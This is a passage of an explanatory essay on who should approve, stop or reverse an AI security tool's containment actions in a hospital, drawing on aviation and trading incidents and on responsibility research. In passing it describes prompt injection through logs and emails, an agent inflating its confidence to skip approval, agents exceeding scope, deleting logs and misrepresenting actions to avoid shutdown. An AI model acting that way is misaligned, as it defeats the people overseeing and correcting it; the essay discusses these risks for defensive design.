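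The result corresponds to one of five levels. At Level 0 (*A* near 0), analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1 (0.2–0.4), the tool advises. At Level 2 (0.4–0.6), it waits for approval before critical actions. At Level 3 (0.7–0.8), it acts while analysts supervise, and at Level 4 (0.9–1.0), it works with minimal oversight.

Mohsin and colleagues don't report values for the weights, so the following examples use 0.5 for both λ₁ and λ₂. The other inputs are also invented.

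| Action | Complexity | Risk | Trust | Autonomy | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.93 | 4 |
| Isolate the file server | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Isolate the file server | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 3 |
| Delete patient records | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.82 | Between 3 and 4 |

The laptop's result is reasonable, and so is the server's when trust is low. But at a trust of 0.7, the tool can isolate the server without approval, although in the framework's description of Level 2, software waits for confirmation before isolating critical servers. The tool gets even more autonomy to delete patient records than to isolate the server, because deletion is a simple task. Different weights could change this order, but with any weights, perfect trust makes *A* equal 1 for every action, however dangerous.

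The definition of trust makes this worse. With equal weights and an uncertainty of 0.3, a tool with perfect explanations (*E* = 1) but a poor record (*P* = 0.4) scores 0.7, the same as a tool with a perfect record and poor explanations. The first would be much more dangerous to run unsupervised on the file server, especially since explanations can increase people's over-reliance on AI.

The formula can also give impossible results. Mohsin and colleagues let each weight λ take any value up to 1, so if both are 1, a task with maximum complexity and risk and no trust gets an autonomy of −1. Requiring the two weights to add up to no more than 1 would fix that. The formula also leaves out time, which is a more serious problem. It gives the same result whether an analyst is watching the screen or asleep, unless someone includes that in the risk score.

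The framework is still a useful reminder that autonomy should vary with the task and the tool's track record. It would be safer if actions such as deleting records always required approval, however much the tool was trusted.

#### What the simulated case shows

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant built on an OpenAI GPT model, in exercises on a simulated port with 55 virtual machines. One team attacked depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and an automated train, while another defended them using CyberAlly.

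They report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first, then gave the tool more freedom as they came to trust it.

The paper describes no control group, such as a similar team facing the same attacks without CyberAlly. Analysts also learned to phrase their requests better during the exercises, and the team adjusted the alert thresholds, so the improvements can't all be credited to the tool, let alone to how it shared authority with people. Mohsin and colleagues do not report values for complexity, risk or trust, so the case does not test the formula or the boundaries between levels. The case does show that a team can operate such a tool at several levels of autonomy in a simulation.

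In the train scenario, CyberAlly isolated industrial controllers before suggesting an inspection of the whole system. Isolating controllers is the kind of action on physical equipment that the official principles treat with caution. Analysts reversed some unintended blocks during the exercises, but the paper does not report how many. That number would have been better evidence of whether the tool's autonomy was justified than the analysts' growing trust was.

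### Acting only when the tool is confident

A simpler rule is to let the tool act when its confidence is above a threshold and hand the case to a person when it is below. Researchers call this handover deferral. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that buyers ask vendors how their AI communicates uncertainty and behaves when its output has low confidence.

The rule only works if the tool is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated tool acts automatically on 200 recommendations made with 95% confidence, it makes about ten mistakes. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, it makes 40, and none of them reaches an analyst. GPT-5's failures on the investigation benchmark were mostly confident wrong answers, which a confidence threshold would let through.

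A tool can also be well calibrated in testing but not in use. Suppose it correctly gives an alert 95% confidence on a test set where 41% of alerts are real, as in the benchmark's alert-sorting test. If the same evidence appears on a network where only 1% of alerts are real, the correct confidence is about 22%. Unless somebody recalibrates the tool, it will still report 95% and isolate machines because of such alerts, nearly four in five of which will be false.

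A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on the machines that matter most. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations to take a machine offline, each with 95% confidence. It is right about 88 of 90 laptops and seven of ten servers. Overall, 95% of the recommendations are right, but three of the ten servers are taken offline by mistake. A hospital should therefore check calibration for servers separately.

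The threshold should also depend on the action. An 80% chance of being right may be enough to isolate a laptop but not to isolate the file server. A single threshold for every action would be too high for the laptop, too low for the server, or both.

### Changing the arrangement during an incident

Inagaki argues that designers should decide "who does what and when", because even a person who is better at a job than the machine may get tired or run out of time. He calls automation adaptive if it reallocates work according to set criteria, such as changes in the environment or in the operator's workload or performance.

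Not every change during an operation is adaptive. In his example, strong winds force pilots to switch to a runway without equipment for automatic landing and fly the approach by hand over mountains. The work moves from the machine to the pilots when they are already under pressure, and the move isn't based on any criterion for who is better placed to do it. A SOC could face the same problem if isolating part of the network cuts its AI tool off from the logs, forcing analysts to take over at the worst point in the incident.

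Mohsin and colleagues describe an earlier security framework, A²C, that can switch between three modes. In the first, AI handles routine alerts alone. In the second, it makes suggestions to speed up an analyst's decisions. In the third, people and AI investigate complex threats together.

A system that changes which actions need approval must have a trigger for the change. With a workload trigger, the tool might stop requesting approval to isolate laptops once ten requests are waiting, so that the analyst can concentrate on servers. With a confidence trigger, it would start requesting approval again when the evidence no longer resembles any earlier case. An unfamiliar attack on many machines would set off both, because the analyst would have too many requests to answer and the tool's confidence would be too low for it to act alone. The hospital has to decide in advance which trigger takes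 precedence, and the decision can differ by action. For example, when the evidence is unclear, the tool could isolate laptops without approval but still request it for servers.

A time trigger takes effect when nobody has answered within a set time. The longer the analyst goes without answering, the more likely it is that she is away, although under the exponential model used earlier, a longer wait does not by itself make the situation more urgent. Suppose she is at her desk 90% of the time and, when there, answers 80% of requests within five minutes and 80% of the rest in the next five. After ten minutes without an answer, there is a 74% chance that she is away. Waiting longer is then unlikely to produce a decision, which makes automatic isolation more attractive.

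#### Engine failure at take-off

Inagaki argues that deciding whether a person or a machine should have authority requires mathematical models and experiments as well as discussion. His analysis of engine failure at take-off supports passing authority to the machine when the person cannot act in time.

V1 is the highest speed during takeoff at which a jet's crew can start to brake and still stop before the end of the runway. If an engine fails, the pilot has to choose between stopping and taking off, and usually bears full responsibility for the choice. Every year, some aircraft run off the runway after an inappropriate decision to stop. Inagaki concluded from his probability model that authority over this decision should move between the pilot and the automation, rather than always staying with one of them.

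As an invented example of why time matters, suppose the aircraft gains four knots every second and the pilot needs three seconds to recognise an engine failure and begin braking. If the engine fails 40 knots below V1, the pilot has ten seconds before the aircraft reaches V1, enough time to question a warning that might be false. If it fails eight knots below V1, the aircraft passes V1 in two seconds, before the pilot can act. A computer could still start braking in time, but whether it should depends on how reliable the warning is, because braking hard near V1 on a false alarm is itself dangerous.

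Unlike the F-16's ground-collision system, the hospital cannot calculate such a deadline for its server. Inagaki's argument applies most clearly to the hospital when the analyst is absent.

Machines can also take over a small part of an action that a person has already chosen. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded to a ground-proximity warning by climbing but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both full thrust and speed brakes. Similarly, if an analyst approves isolating a server but overlooks a remote connection through which the intruder still controls it, the tool could close that connection without asking again, because she has already decided to cut the server off.

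#### Who decides to switch

Letting the machine take authority conflicts with the principle of human-centred automation, which requires a person to remain the final authority. It also seems to conflict with the official advice that people should decide when approval is needed.

A fixed rule avoids much of this conflict. If the hospital's managers decide that the tool may isolate the file server after ten minutes without a reply, they have made the decision and the tool only applies it. They lose that control if the tool determines when a situation is too urgent to wait for approval. Confidence thresholds fall in between, because people set the threshold but the tool calculates the confidence.

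Even the fixed rule may not satisfy the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want human approval before every high-impact action. The hospital could argue that its managers gave that approval in advance, but they did so without seeing this incident's evidence, and reviewing the evidence is much of the purpose of an approval step. The rule is easier to defend if it covers one named server and applies only when nobody has answered.

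### Confusion and manipulation

When the arrangement changes, so does the result of doing nothing. At 03:05, the file server stays connected if the analyst does nothing, but at 03:10 the tool disconnects it unless she responds. An analyst who returns to her desk at 03:09 may believe that the request will stay open until she answers and start reading carefully. Under a workload trigger, she could make the opposite mistake and assume that the tool is still isolating laptops after it has gone back to requesting approval. Both are mode errors of the kind described earlier.

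Each request should therefore show what will happen if the analyst doesn't answer, and when. A sound can announce when the tool switches between asking for approval and acting automatically, and it should not switch too often. If it stops asking when ten requests are waiting and starts again at nine, it could switch with every new alert. Starting again at five would make it switch less often, but the analyst would then supervise automatic actions for longer than her workload requires.

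Inagaki warns in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) that switching can also cause the out-of-the-loop performance problem. If the tool handles the easy part of an attack and hands over when its confidence falls, the analyst has to take on the hard part without having followed what came before.

Attackers can exploit every trigger. If a heavy workload makes the tool act alone, an intruder could flood the SOC with false alerts, then plant evidence that leads the tool to isolate the wrong machines. If low confidence makes the tool ask for approval, the intruder could add contradictory evidence and gain time while the request waits. An intruder who wants a server offline could exploit a time trigger by attacking when nobody is at the desk.

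An AI agent gives attackers another route because it reads material they can write. Slankamenac warned in IT-Online that emails, logs and tickets may contain text designed to push an agent towards a particular action. So even collecting logs, the safest action in the table, can affect what the agent does next.

The agent might also cause the switch itself, because it calculates its own confidence. An agent that favours quick containment could report 96% instead of 90% and avoid the approval step, even without an attacker's help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around human-in-the-loop processes. They also suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check an agent's reports against the logs.

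Triggers that the attacker and the agent can't easily influence are safer. The staff rota, or an analyst's failure to answer a direct call, is harder to fake than a surge in alerts. The hospital can also limit what the tool may do without approval after a switch. If ten minutes without a reply lets the tool isolate only the file server, an intruder who provokes the switch can still disrupt the wards, but can't use it to shut down the ventilation or delete patients' records.

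## Who can stop or reverse an action, and how that right is enforced

Limits like these need something to enforce them, and so does a person's right to override the tool. "Override" covers four rights: to refuse a recommendation, stop an action under way, reverse a finished action, or switch the tool off. A product can offer one without the others.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat approving an agent's action, interrupting it while it is running and reversing it later as separate control points, but they do not say who should hold each right during an incident. The allocation below is a judgement about a typical hospital. The incident commander is in charge of the response, and the system owner is the manager who is responsible for a server and knows what depends on it.

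| Right | Who should hold it | How fast it must work | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a recommendation | The analyst, with the system owner's advice on critical systems | Before the request expires | Whatever the attacker did while she was deciding |
| Stop an action under way | Any analyst, without asking anyone | Seconds | The steps that have already finished |
| Reverse a finished action | The analyst for a laptop, the incident commander and system owner for the file server | Minutes | Lost work, harm to patients, deleted data |
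| Switch the tool off | Any analyst can suspend it, but only the incident commander can restart it | Seconds | Every action the tool has already taken |

Executives are too hard to reach at 03:00 to hold any right that must be used urgently. They decide in advance which services the hospital can interrupt and later, if a serious failure makes them reconsider the tool, whether to keep it.

Stopping a playbook partway can be worse than either finishing it or never starting it. Suppose a playbook first disables the accounts that used the file server and then cuts the intruder's connection. If the analyst stops it between those steps, the staff are locked out and the intruder is still connected. The playbook's designers should mark the points where it can stop safely and show the analyst how far it has got.

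Reconnecting the file server can let an attacker back in, so two people should have to approve it: the system owner, who knows how badly the wards need the server, and the incident commander, who knows whether the intruder may still be active. Each needs a deputy who can decide for them when they are asleep.

The best way to switch off the tool is to withdraw its power to act while letting it continue to collect evidence. Some agents start sub-agents, and the agencies warn that operators cannot always see them, so closing the main program may leave others running. Revoking the credentials they all depend on is more reliable. Machines already isolated should stay isolated until a person reviews them. Otherwise, switching off the tool would reconnect every infected machine at once.

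### An instruction compared with a permission

The hospital could use the tool's prompt, the text that instructs the model, to forbid it from isolating the intensive-care server without approval. The model would probably obey nearly every time, but a prompt only influences which actions the model attempts. The model processes the prompt alongside everything else, including logs that an intruder may have written, and the agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. Several agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. One of them, discussed in a notice by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

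The network equipment enforces permissions when it receives the model's command. If the tool's account has no right to isolate the intensive-care server, the equipment rejects the command, regardless of why the model sent it. In the agencies' scenario of the agent that cleaned up the firewall logs, an instruction to preserve the logs would have made the deletion less likely, but denying the agent's account the right to delete them would have prevented it.

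Permissions mainly limit how much damage a bad decision by the tool can do. They do not improve its decisions, since an account allowed to isolate any office laptop can still isolate the wrong one.

### Enforcing a limit step by step

Suppose the hospital lets its tool isolate the file server if nobody answers within ten minutes. The tool first needs its own account. If it shares an administrator's account, the hospital cannot withdraw the tool's rights without locking out the administrator, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted.

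A separate program then checks every request against the hospital's policy, including who is asking, which server they want to isolate, and whether ten minutes have passed without an answer. If the program grants permission at 03:00 and does not check again, the analyst's refusal at 03:09 has no effect. The agencies describe a similar failure in a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions from start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

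The check should also cover the rights of the person making the request. Otherwise, someone with few rights could get a more powerful agent to do what they could not do themselves, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. For example, a receptionist who is not allowed to isolate a server should not be able to have the tool do it.

The same program holds the list of protected systems, such as the intensive-care server, and the tool must not be able to edit that list. Containing a listed system should require a person's approval rather than be prohibited, because an intruder who learned what was on the list would otherwise know where the tool could not act.

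If the request passes, the program issues a credential that works only for isolating this server and expires after a few minutes. The agencies recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. An intruder who takes over the tool an hour later has no standing permission to isolate anything. The weakness is that if the attack has disabled the program, the tool cannot contain anything, and the analyst needs another way to isolate the server by hand.

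Before the isolation takes effect, the software records the server's network settings and which accounts could use it. Without that record, the person who reverses the action has to reconstruct the settings from memory. Restoring the recorded settings without checking them can erase a repair that a colleague made at 03:20 or restore the intruder's access along with everyone else's.

The isolation itself can have a time limit, so that it ends after, say, 30 minutes unless somebody renews it. This protects the wards from a mistaken isolation that everyone has forgotten. But if the attack is real and nobody is at the desk to renew the isolation, the intruder can resume the attack when it expires. The hospital model assumes a $500,000 loss from a real attack that resumes. If an alert has a 90% chance of being real, letting the isolation lapse makes sense only if staying offline during a false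 alarm would cost more than $4.5 million. At a 10% chance, the figure is about $56,000. Automatic expiry therefore suits weak evidence. When the evidence is strong, the time limit should trigger a phone call to the incident commander and leave the server isolated.

If the tool can renew its own isolations, the limit protects the wards only when the tool has stopped working.

Finally, the network equipment and the policy program write their own logs, which the tool cannot change. The agencies recommend keeping agents in environments with no write access to logs. An analyst who wants to reverse an action needs to know exactly what happened, and the tool's own account could be wrong. Even a protected log can be misleading if an intruder has been using the tool's identity, because every entry will look like the tool's normal work.

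### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American share-trading firm, had no tested way to stop its automation when it failed on 1 August 2012. The software was not AI, but switching it off posed the same problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

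Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that sends orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, leaving an old, defective function on it. That morning, 212 customer orders triggered the function, which kept sending orders long after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

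Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, and nothing connected the limit to the router.

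Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. Returning to an earlier state made the problem worse, so a SOC that records prior states for rollback also needs to know which of them are safe.

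Disconnecting the router would have had a downside, since it normally handled at least one per cent of all trading in listed US shares. An analyst deciding whether to switch off a security tool during an attack faces a similar dilemma, and she is likely to hesitate unless the hospital has told her in advance when to do it. One possible rule is that if the tool isolates ten machines and nobody can explain why, she suspends it before looking for the cause.

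The hospital should also practise suspending the tool. If the tool isolates a machine every 30 seconds and suspending it takes six minutes because somebody has to find a password, it will isolate another 12 machines in that time.

### Opposite orders over Überlingen

None of the four rights covers the case where a person and a machine give opposite orders at the same moment. This happened on 1 July 2002 near Überlingen in southern Germany, before a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided, killing all 71 people on board both planes.

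Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, and from the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

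| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The system tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending on the system's advice |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing's crew followed the system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. A co-pilot on the Tupolev pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know about the system's advice and did not hear the Boeing's report, because he was dealing with a third aircraft at another workstation.

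The BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against the system's advice. It also identified organisational causes. The air navigation company had tolerated a single controller working at night while the other rested. International and airline rules on the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against the system's advice but also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, and it gave no clear instructions for when the two disagreed.

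A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich because Zurich's telephone system was faulty. According to the FAA, he could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside his own area.

Three months later, the BFU recommended that pilots follow the system whatever the controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective that November. The current British rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to follow the system even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

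The collision-avoidance system takes priority over the controller only once it issues an order to climb or descend. Until then, pilots must obey the controller, according to *ACAS Bulletin 22*. The British rule *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot in command responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

Pilots also often fail to follow the rule. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski describe a study of radar data covering nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of the system's orders, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. Radar cannot show what the pilots were thinking, and FlightGlobal notes that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, did not claim to have measured the effect on safety. But a written priority rule evidently does not guarantee that people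 will follow it in a few stressful seconds. Airbus made its A380 and A350 fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would react slowly or wrongly, according to the press report *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*.

### When an analyst and a tool act on the same server

Suppose the hospital's analyst wants to move the wards to a standby server before she isolates the file server, so she starts copying their documents across. The tool detects a large transfer from a suspect machine and isolates the standby server. Unaware of this, she isolates the file server, leaving the wards without either server. Each action was reasonable by itself, just as either aircraft could have descended safely if the other had climbed.

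While the analyst is at her desk, her explicit order about a named server should override the hospital's tool. Aviation gives the machine priority, but its reasons mostly do not apply to the hospital. The collision-avoidance system does one narrow job, when the controller has already failed to keep the aircraft apart and there is no time to consult him. It also coordinates its orders so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The hospital's tool has not coordinated with the analyst, and an intruder may be trying to deceive it.

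The hospital can also prevent many of these conflicts. Before working on a server, the analyst could reserve it in the software that carries out both her commands and the tool's. For the next 15 minutes, say, the tool would need her approval to act on that server. If she reconnects a server that the tool has isolated, the tool should need new evidence to isolate it again. Otherwise, she and the tool could keep undoing each other's actions.

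Each also has to know immediately what the other has done. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, and the controller missed the report. The BFU later recommended work on sending the system's orders to controllers automatically. Similarly, the network equipment should send the notice that the server is offline, rather than leaving the tool or a colleague to report it.

### Whether the tool may block a person

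The best argument for letting the tool override some human commands is that an account may be stolen. The hospital's intruder is using an administrator's account, so a tool that always obeys administrators will obey the intruder. Genuine staff also make mistakes at 03:00, such as deleting the only clean backup.

Some regulators already require automatic systems to block certain orders placed by people. The SEC rule that Knight broke requires brokers to use automatic controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or appear erroneous, including orders from customers who direct their own trading. These controls use fixed thresholds that the firm chooses in advance, so they are much easier to predict and test than an AI tool's assessment of what an analyst is doing.

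The main objection to letting the tool block an analyst is that people supervise it to correct its mistakes. If it wrongly flags the file server as infected and can also block the analyst from reconnecting it, she cannot correct the error. An intruder could exploit this by making her account look suspicious, so that the tool stops her from responding to the attack. She may also have a good reason that the tool cannot detect, such as a surgeon's immediate need for a document.

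Delaying a command keeps some of the benefit of refusing it and does less harm if the command is sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts give 200 high-impact commands a year, 2% of them mistakes, and that the tool holds half of the mistakes and 5% of the sound commands for a second person to review. It would hold two mistakes and about ten sound commands. Delaying each of those ten by five minutes is reasonable if it saves a backup. If the tool refused them outright, the hospital would lose ten sound actions a year, perhaps some during an attack.

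Fixed rules could block a few actions that are never urgent, such as deleting audit logs. When relying on its own judgement, the tool could at most delay a command and ask a second person to review it. Reconnecting a server is a harder case because acting too late or too early can do serious harm. The analyst should be able to end the delay early by logging a reason.

No delay should apply to stopping the tool or switching it off. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, and even a tool that reports its actions accurately might classify the command to suspend it as part of the attack. The hospital should keep the credentials for suspending the tool outside any system the tool can change. An intruder who stole them could switch off the hospital's defences, so each use should immediately alert a second person, who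 can restart the tool if the analyst did not suspend it.

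## Who is responsible when the AI or the human is wrong

An analyst who has the right to stop a tool can expect questions when she doesn't use it. Suppose the 03:00 alarm was false, and that while the file server was offline a nurse gave a patient the wrong dose from an outdated medication list. People who ask who was responsible could mean four different things:

- Causal responsibility concerns who or what contributed to the harm.
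- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for it.
- Organisational responsibility concerns whose job it was to prevent the harm, and who has to explain what happened.
- Legal responsibility concerns who must pay compensation or face a penalty.

Whoever contributed to the harm is often not the person or organization that deserves blame or owes compensation. The administrator contributed to the harm by telling nobody about his work on the backups, but he may deserve little blame if the hospital had no procedure for reporting maintenance. The hospital may have to compensate the patient even if all its staff acted sensibly.

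The table gives a judgement about who would usually bear each kind of responsibility for the wrongful isolation. The legal row varies by country.

| Responsibility | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The tool's advice and the analyst's approval | The tool's action and the missing veto | The tool's action |
| Moral | The analyst, if she had the time and evidence to know better | The analyst, if she had a real chance to stop it | Whoever chose to run the tool this way |
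| Organisational | The analyst for the decision, her managers for the review process | The manager who authorised automatic isolation, the analyst for monitoring it | The manager who authorised it |
| Legal | Usually the hospital, perhaps with a claim against the vendor | The same | The same |

If the analyst had no real chance to judge the case, the blame moves to the people who designed the arrangement, whatever its label.

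The human can also be wrong. If the alarm was real and the analyst refused the isolation, her refusal helped the ransomware run, but whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have known at 03:12. A hospital that judges only by results gives her a reason to approve isolations she doubts, because she can blame the tool if she follows bad advice but bears the blame alone if she overrules good advice.

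### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. In his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between suitable alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator this control by specifying how the machine will behave. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

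A machine that learns while in use disrupts this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

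Matthias rejects the idea that an approval step can easily close the responsibility gap. In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, he writes that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. This overstates the point, since a tool can also make an expert faster, but it fits a hospital that buys automatic containment because nobody is at the desk at night.

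Critics reply that ordinary standards of care cover most of these cases. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), an experimental study of blame, cites Köhler and colleagues for the view that negligence and recklessness "plug" the vast majority of supposed gaps. The hospital's managers can predict that the tool will make some mistakes, even if they cannot predict which server it will wrongly isolate. If they let it act on the file server without testing it first, they were negligent in the ordinary sense. Matthias similarly concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings.

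That reply seems right for most wrongful isolations, but it doesn't cover cases where everybody took reasonable care and the tool still failed in a way nobody foresaw. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of accidents that have no culprit through insurance and taxation. So the hospital can arrange compensation even where blame would be unfair.

### What counts as meaningful control

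Even philosophers who believe in the responsibility gap accept that enough human control could prevent it. *In the loop, out of sync* summarises two conditions for such control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. Under the tracking condition, the system must reliably respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

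Neither condition requires approval. The hospital could have an analyst in the loop and still fail both, if the tool doesn't account for the wards' need for the server and the analyst doesn't know that the tool never checks the maintenance calendar. An automatic tool could meet both if it accounts for the calendar and the wards' need, and the manager who authorised it has studied its mistakes.

The tracking and tracing conditions describe control better than the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do, but they are hard to apply. The security team's main concern may be the intruder, while the ward's is the medication list, and the tracking condition doesn't settle which should take priority. Understanding also comes in degrees. A manager who has read the vendor's error rates understands something about the tool, but the tracing condition includes no test for whether that is enough.

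### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned about people blaming the wrong person than about them having nobody to blame. In 2019 she described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

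*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) explains that designers often keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so. This can leave the operator with a duty but without the authority, information or influence to carry it out.

Elish's warning doesn't clear every operator. An analyst who had ten quiet minutes and approved the isolation without opening the evidence deserves some of the blame. A fair inquiry would ask what a competent colleague could have done with the same screen and time. The Army's assessment of the Patriot shootdowns came close to this when it traced the crews' conduct to their training and command culture.

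In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, took the criticism further, arguing that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that policies demand and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can point to its human reviewers instead of showing that its tool works, and the reviewers take the blame when it fails. Green would require agencies, before adopting a tool, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

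The evidence on weak review supports the first half of Green's argument. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it requires knowing what an agency would have bought if it could not have promised human oversight. One objection is that a weak reviewer may be better than none. In the hospital model, even a reviewer who misses most false alarms is worth having if wrongful isolations do enough harm. But the hospital would have to measure how often she catches false alarms to know this, so it would still need the evidence Green demands.

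### Measuring the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer try to put a number on a person's causal responsibility. Their measure uses entropy, written *H*, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A certain result has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If *Y* is the tool's classification of a case and *Z* is what finally happens, the person's share is

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and the numerator is what remains once the tool's output is known. This is the form for tools that sort cases into two classes. The general definition conditions on everything the automation does, including the information it gathers. The share is 0 if the tool's output settles the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the tool. To calculate the numerator, one subtracts *H*(*Y*) from the joint entropy of *Z* and *Y*. (Two of Douer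 and Meyer's later papers misprint the term to subtract.)

Suppose that a tool recommends isolation in half of all cases, and that the reviewer departs from its advice 5% of the time in each direction. Isolation and no isolation are then equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits,

which makes her share 0.29. It is much larger than 5% because even occasional departures make the outcome a good deal harder to predict from the tool's advice.

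Douer and Meyer show that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility if one ignores time. The share depends on how often the human changes the outcome. For example, suppose the hospital's tool recommends isolating a server in 10% of cases and the analyst never isolates one otherwise. If she stops 30% of the recommended isolations, her share is 0.24, whether she refuses approval or uses a veto. If a short veto window lets her stop only 5% of them, her share falls to 0.06.

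The measure does not show whether the reviewer's changes are improvements. A reviewer who departs from the advice in 5% of cases scores 0.29, whether she picks those cases at random or departs only when the tool is wrong. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores 1. A reviewer who checks every case carefully and always finds the tool right scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite of what it recommends. In both cases, the tool's output predicts the outcome perfectly.

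The score also depends on which cases are counted. If the hospital counts only the cases in which the tool recommends isolation, *Y* never varies, and the analyst scores 1 even if she rejects just 3% of the recommendations. The measure also assumes stable conditions. It is useful for comparing designs by a person's average influence, but it is a poor basis for blaming that person for one incident.

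It predicts that when the automation is three times as sensitive as the person, the person's optimal share is below 10% if both weigh the two kinds of error similarly, but 40–50% if their decision thresholds differ by a factor of more than ten. This matters when buying a tool, because a vendor may worry far more about a missed attack than an unnecessary isolation, while a hospital worries about both. The hospital's analyst should then rely less on the tool's recommendations, even if it detects attacks much better than she does.

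### How responsible people feel

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students. Each student acted as a factory inspector and judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified it. Half of the students did an easy version of the task and half did a hard one. All of them used two aids, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

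After working with each aid, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | Aid | Share if the student used the aid optimally | Actual share | Student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' ratings followed the same order across the four conditions as the actual shares, so the students had a fair sense of their influence. The low-ability students with the accurate aid took on almost four times the optimal share and would have done better by simply obeying the light. So a larger human share was a sign of worse decisions here.

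In these ratings, the students reported how much they had used the aid and relied on it, not how guilty they felt, and nobody was harmed. A student who rated her contribution at 2.5 might still have felt terrible if a defective part had injured somebody.

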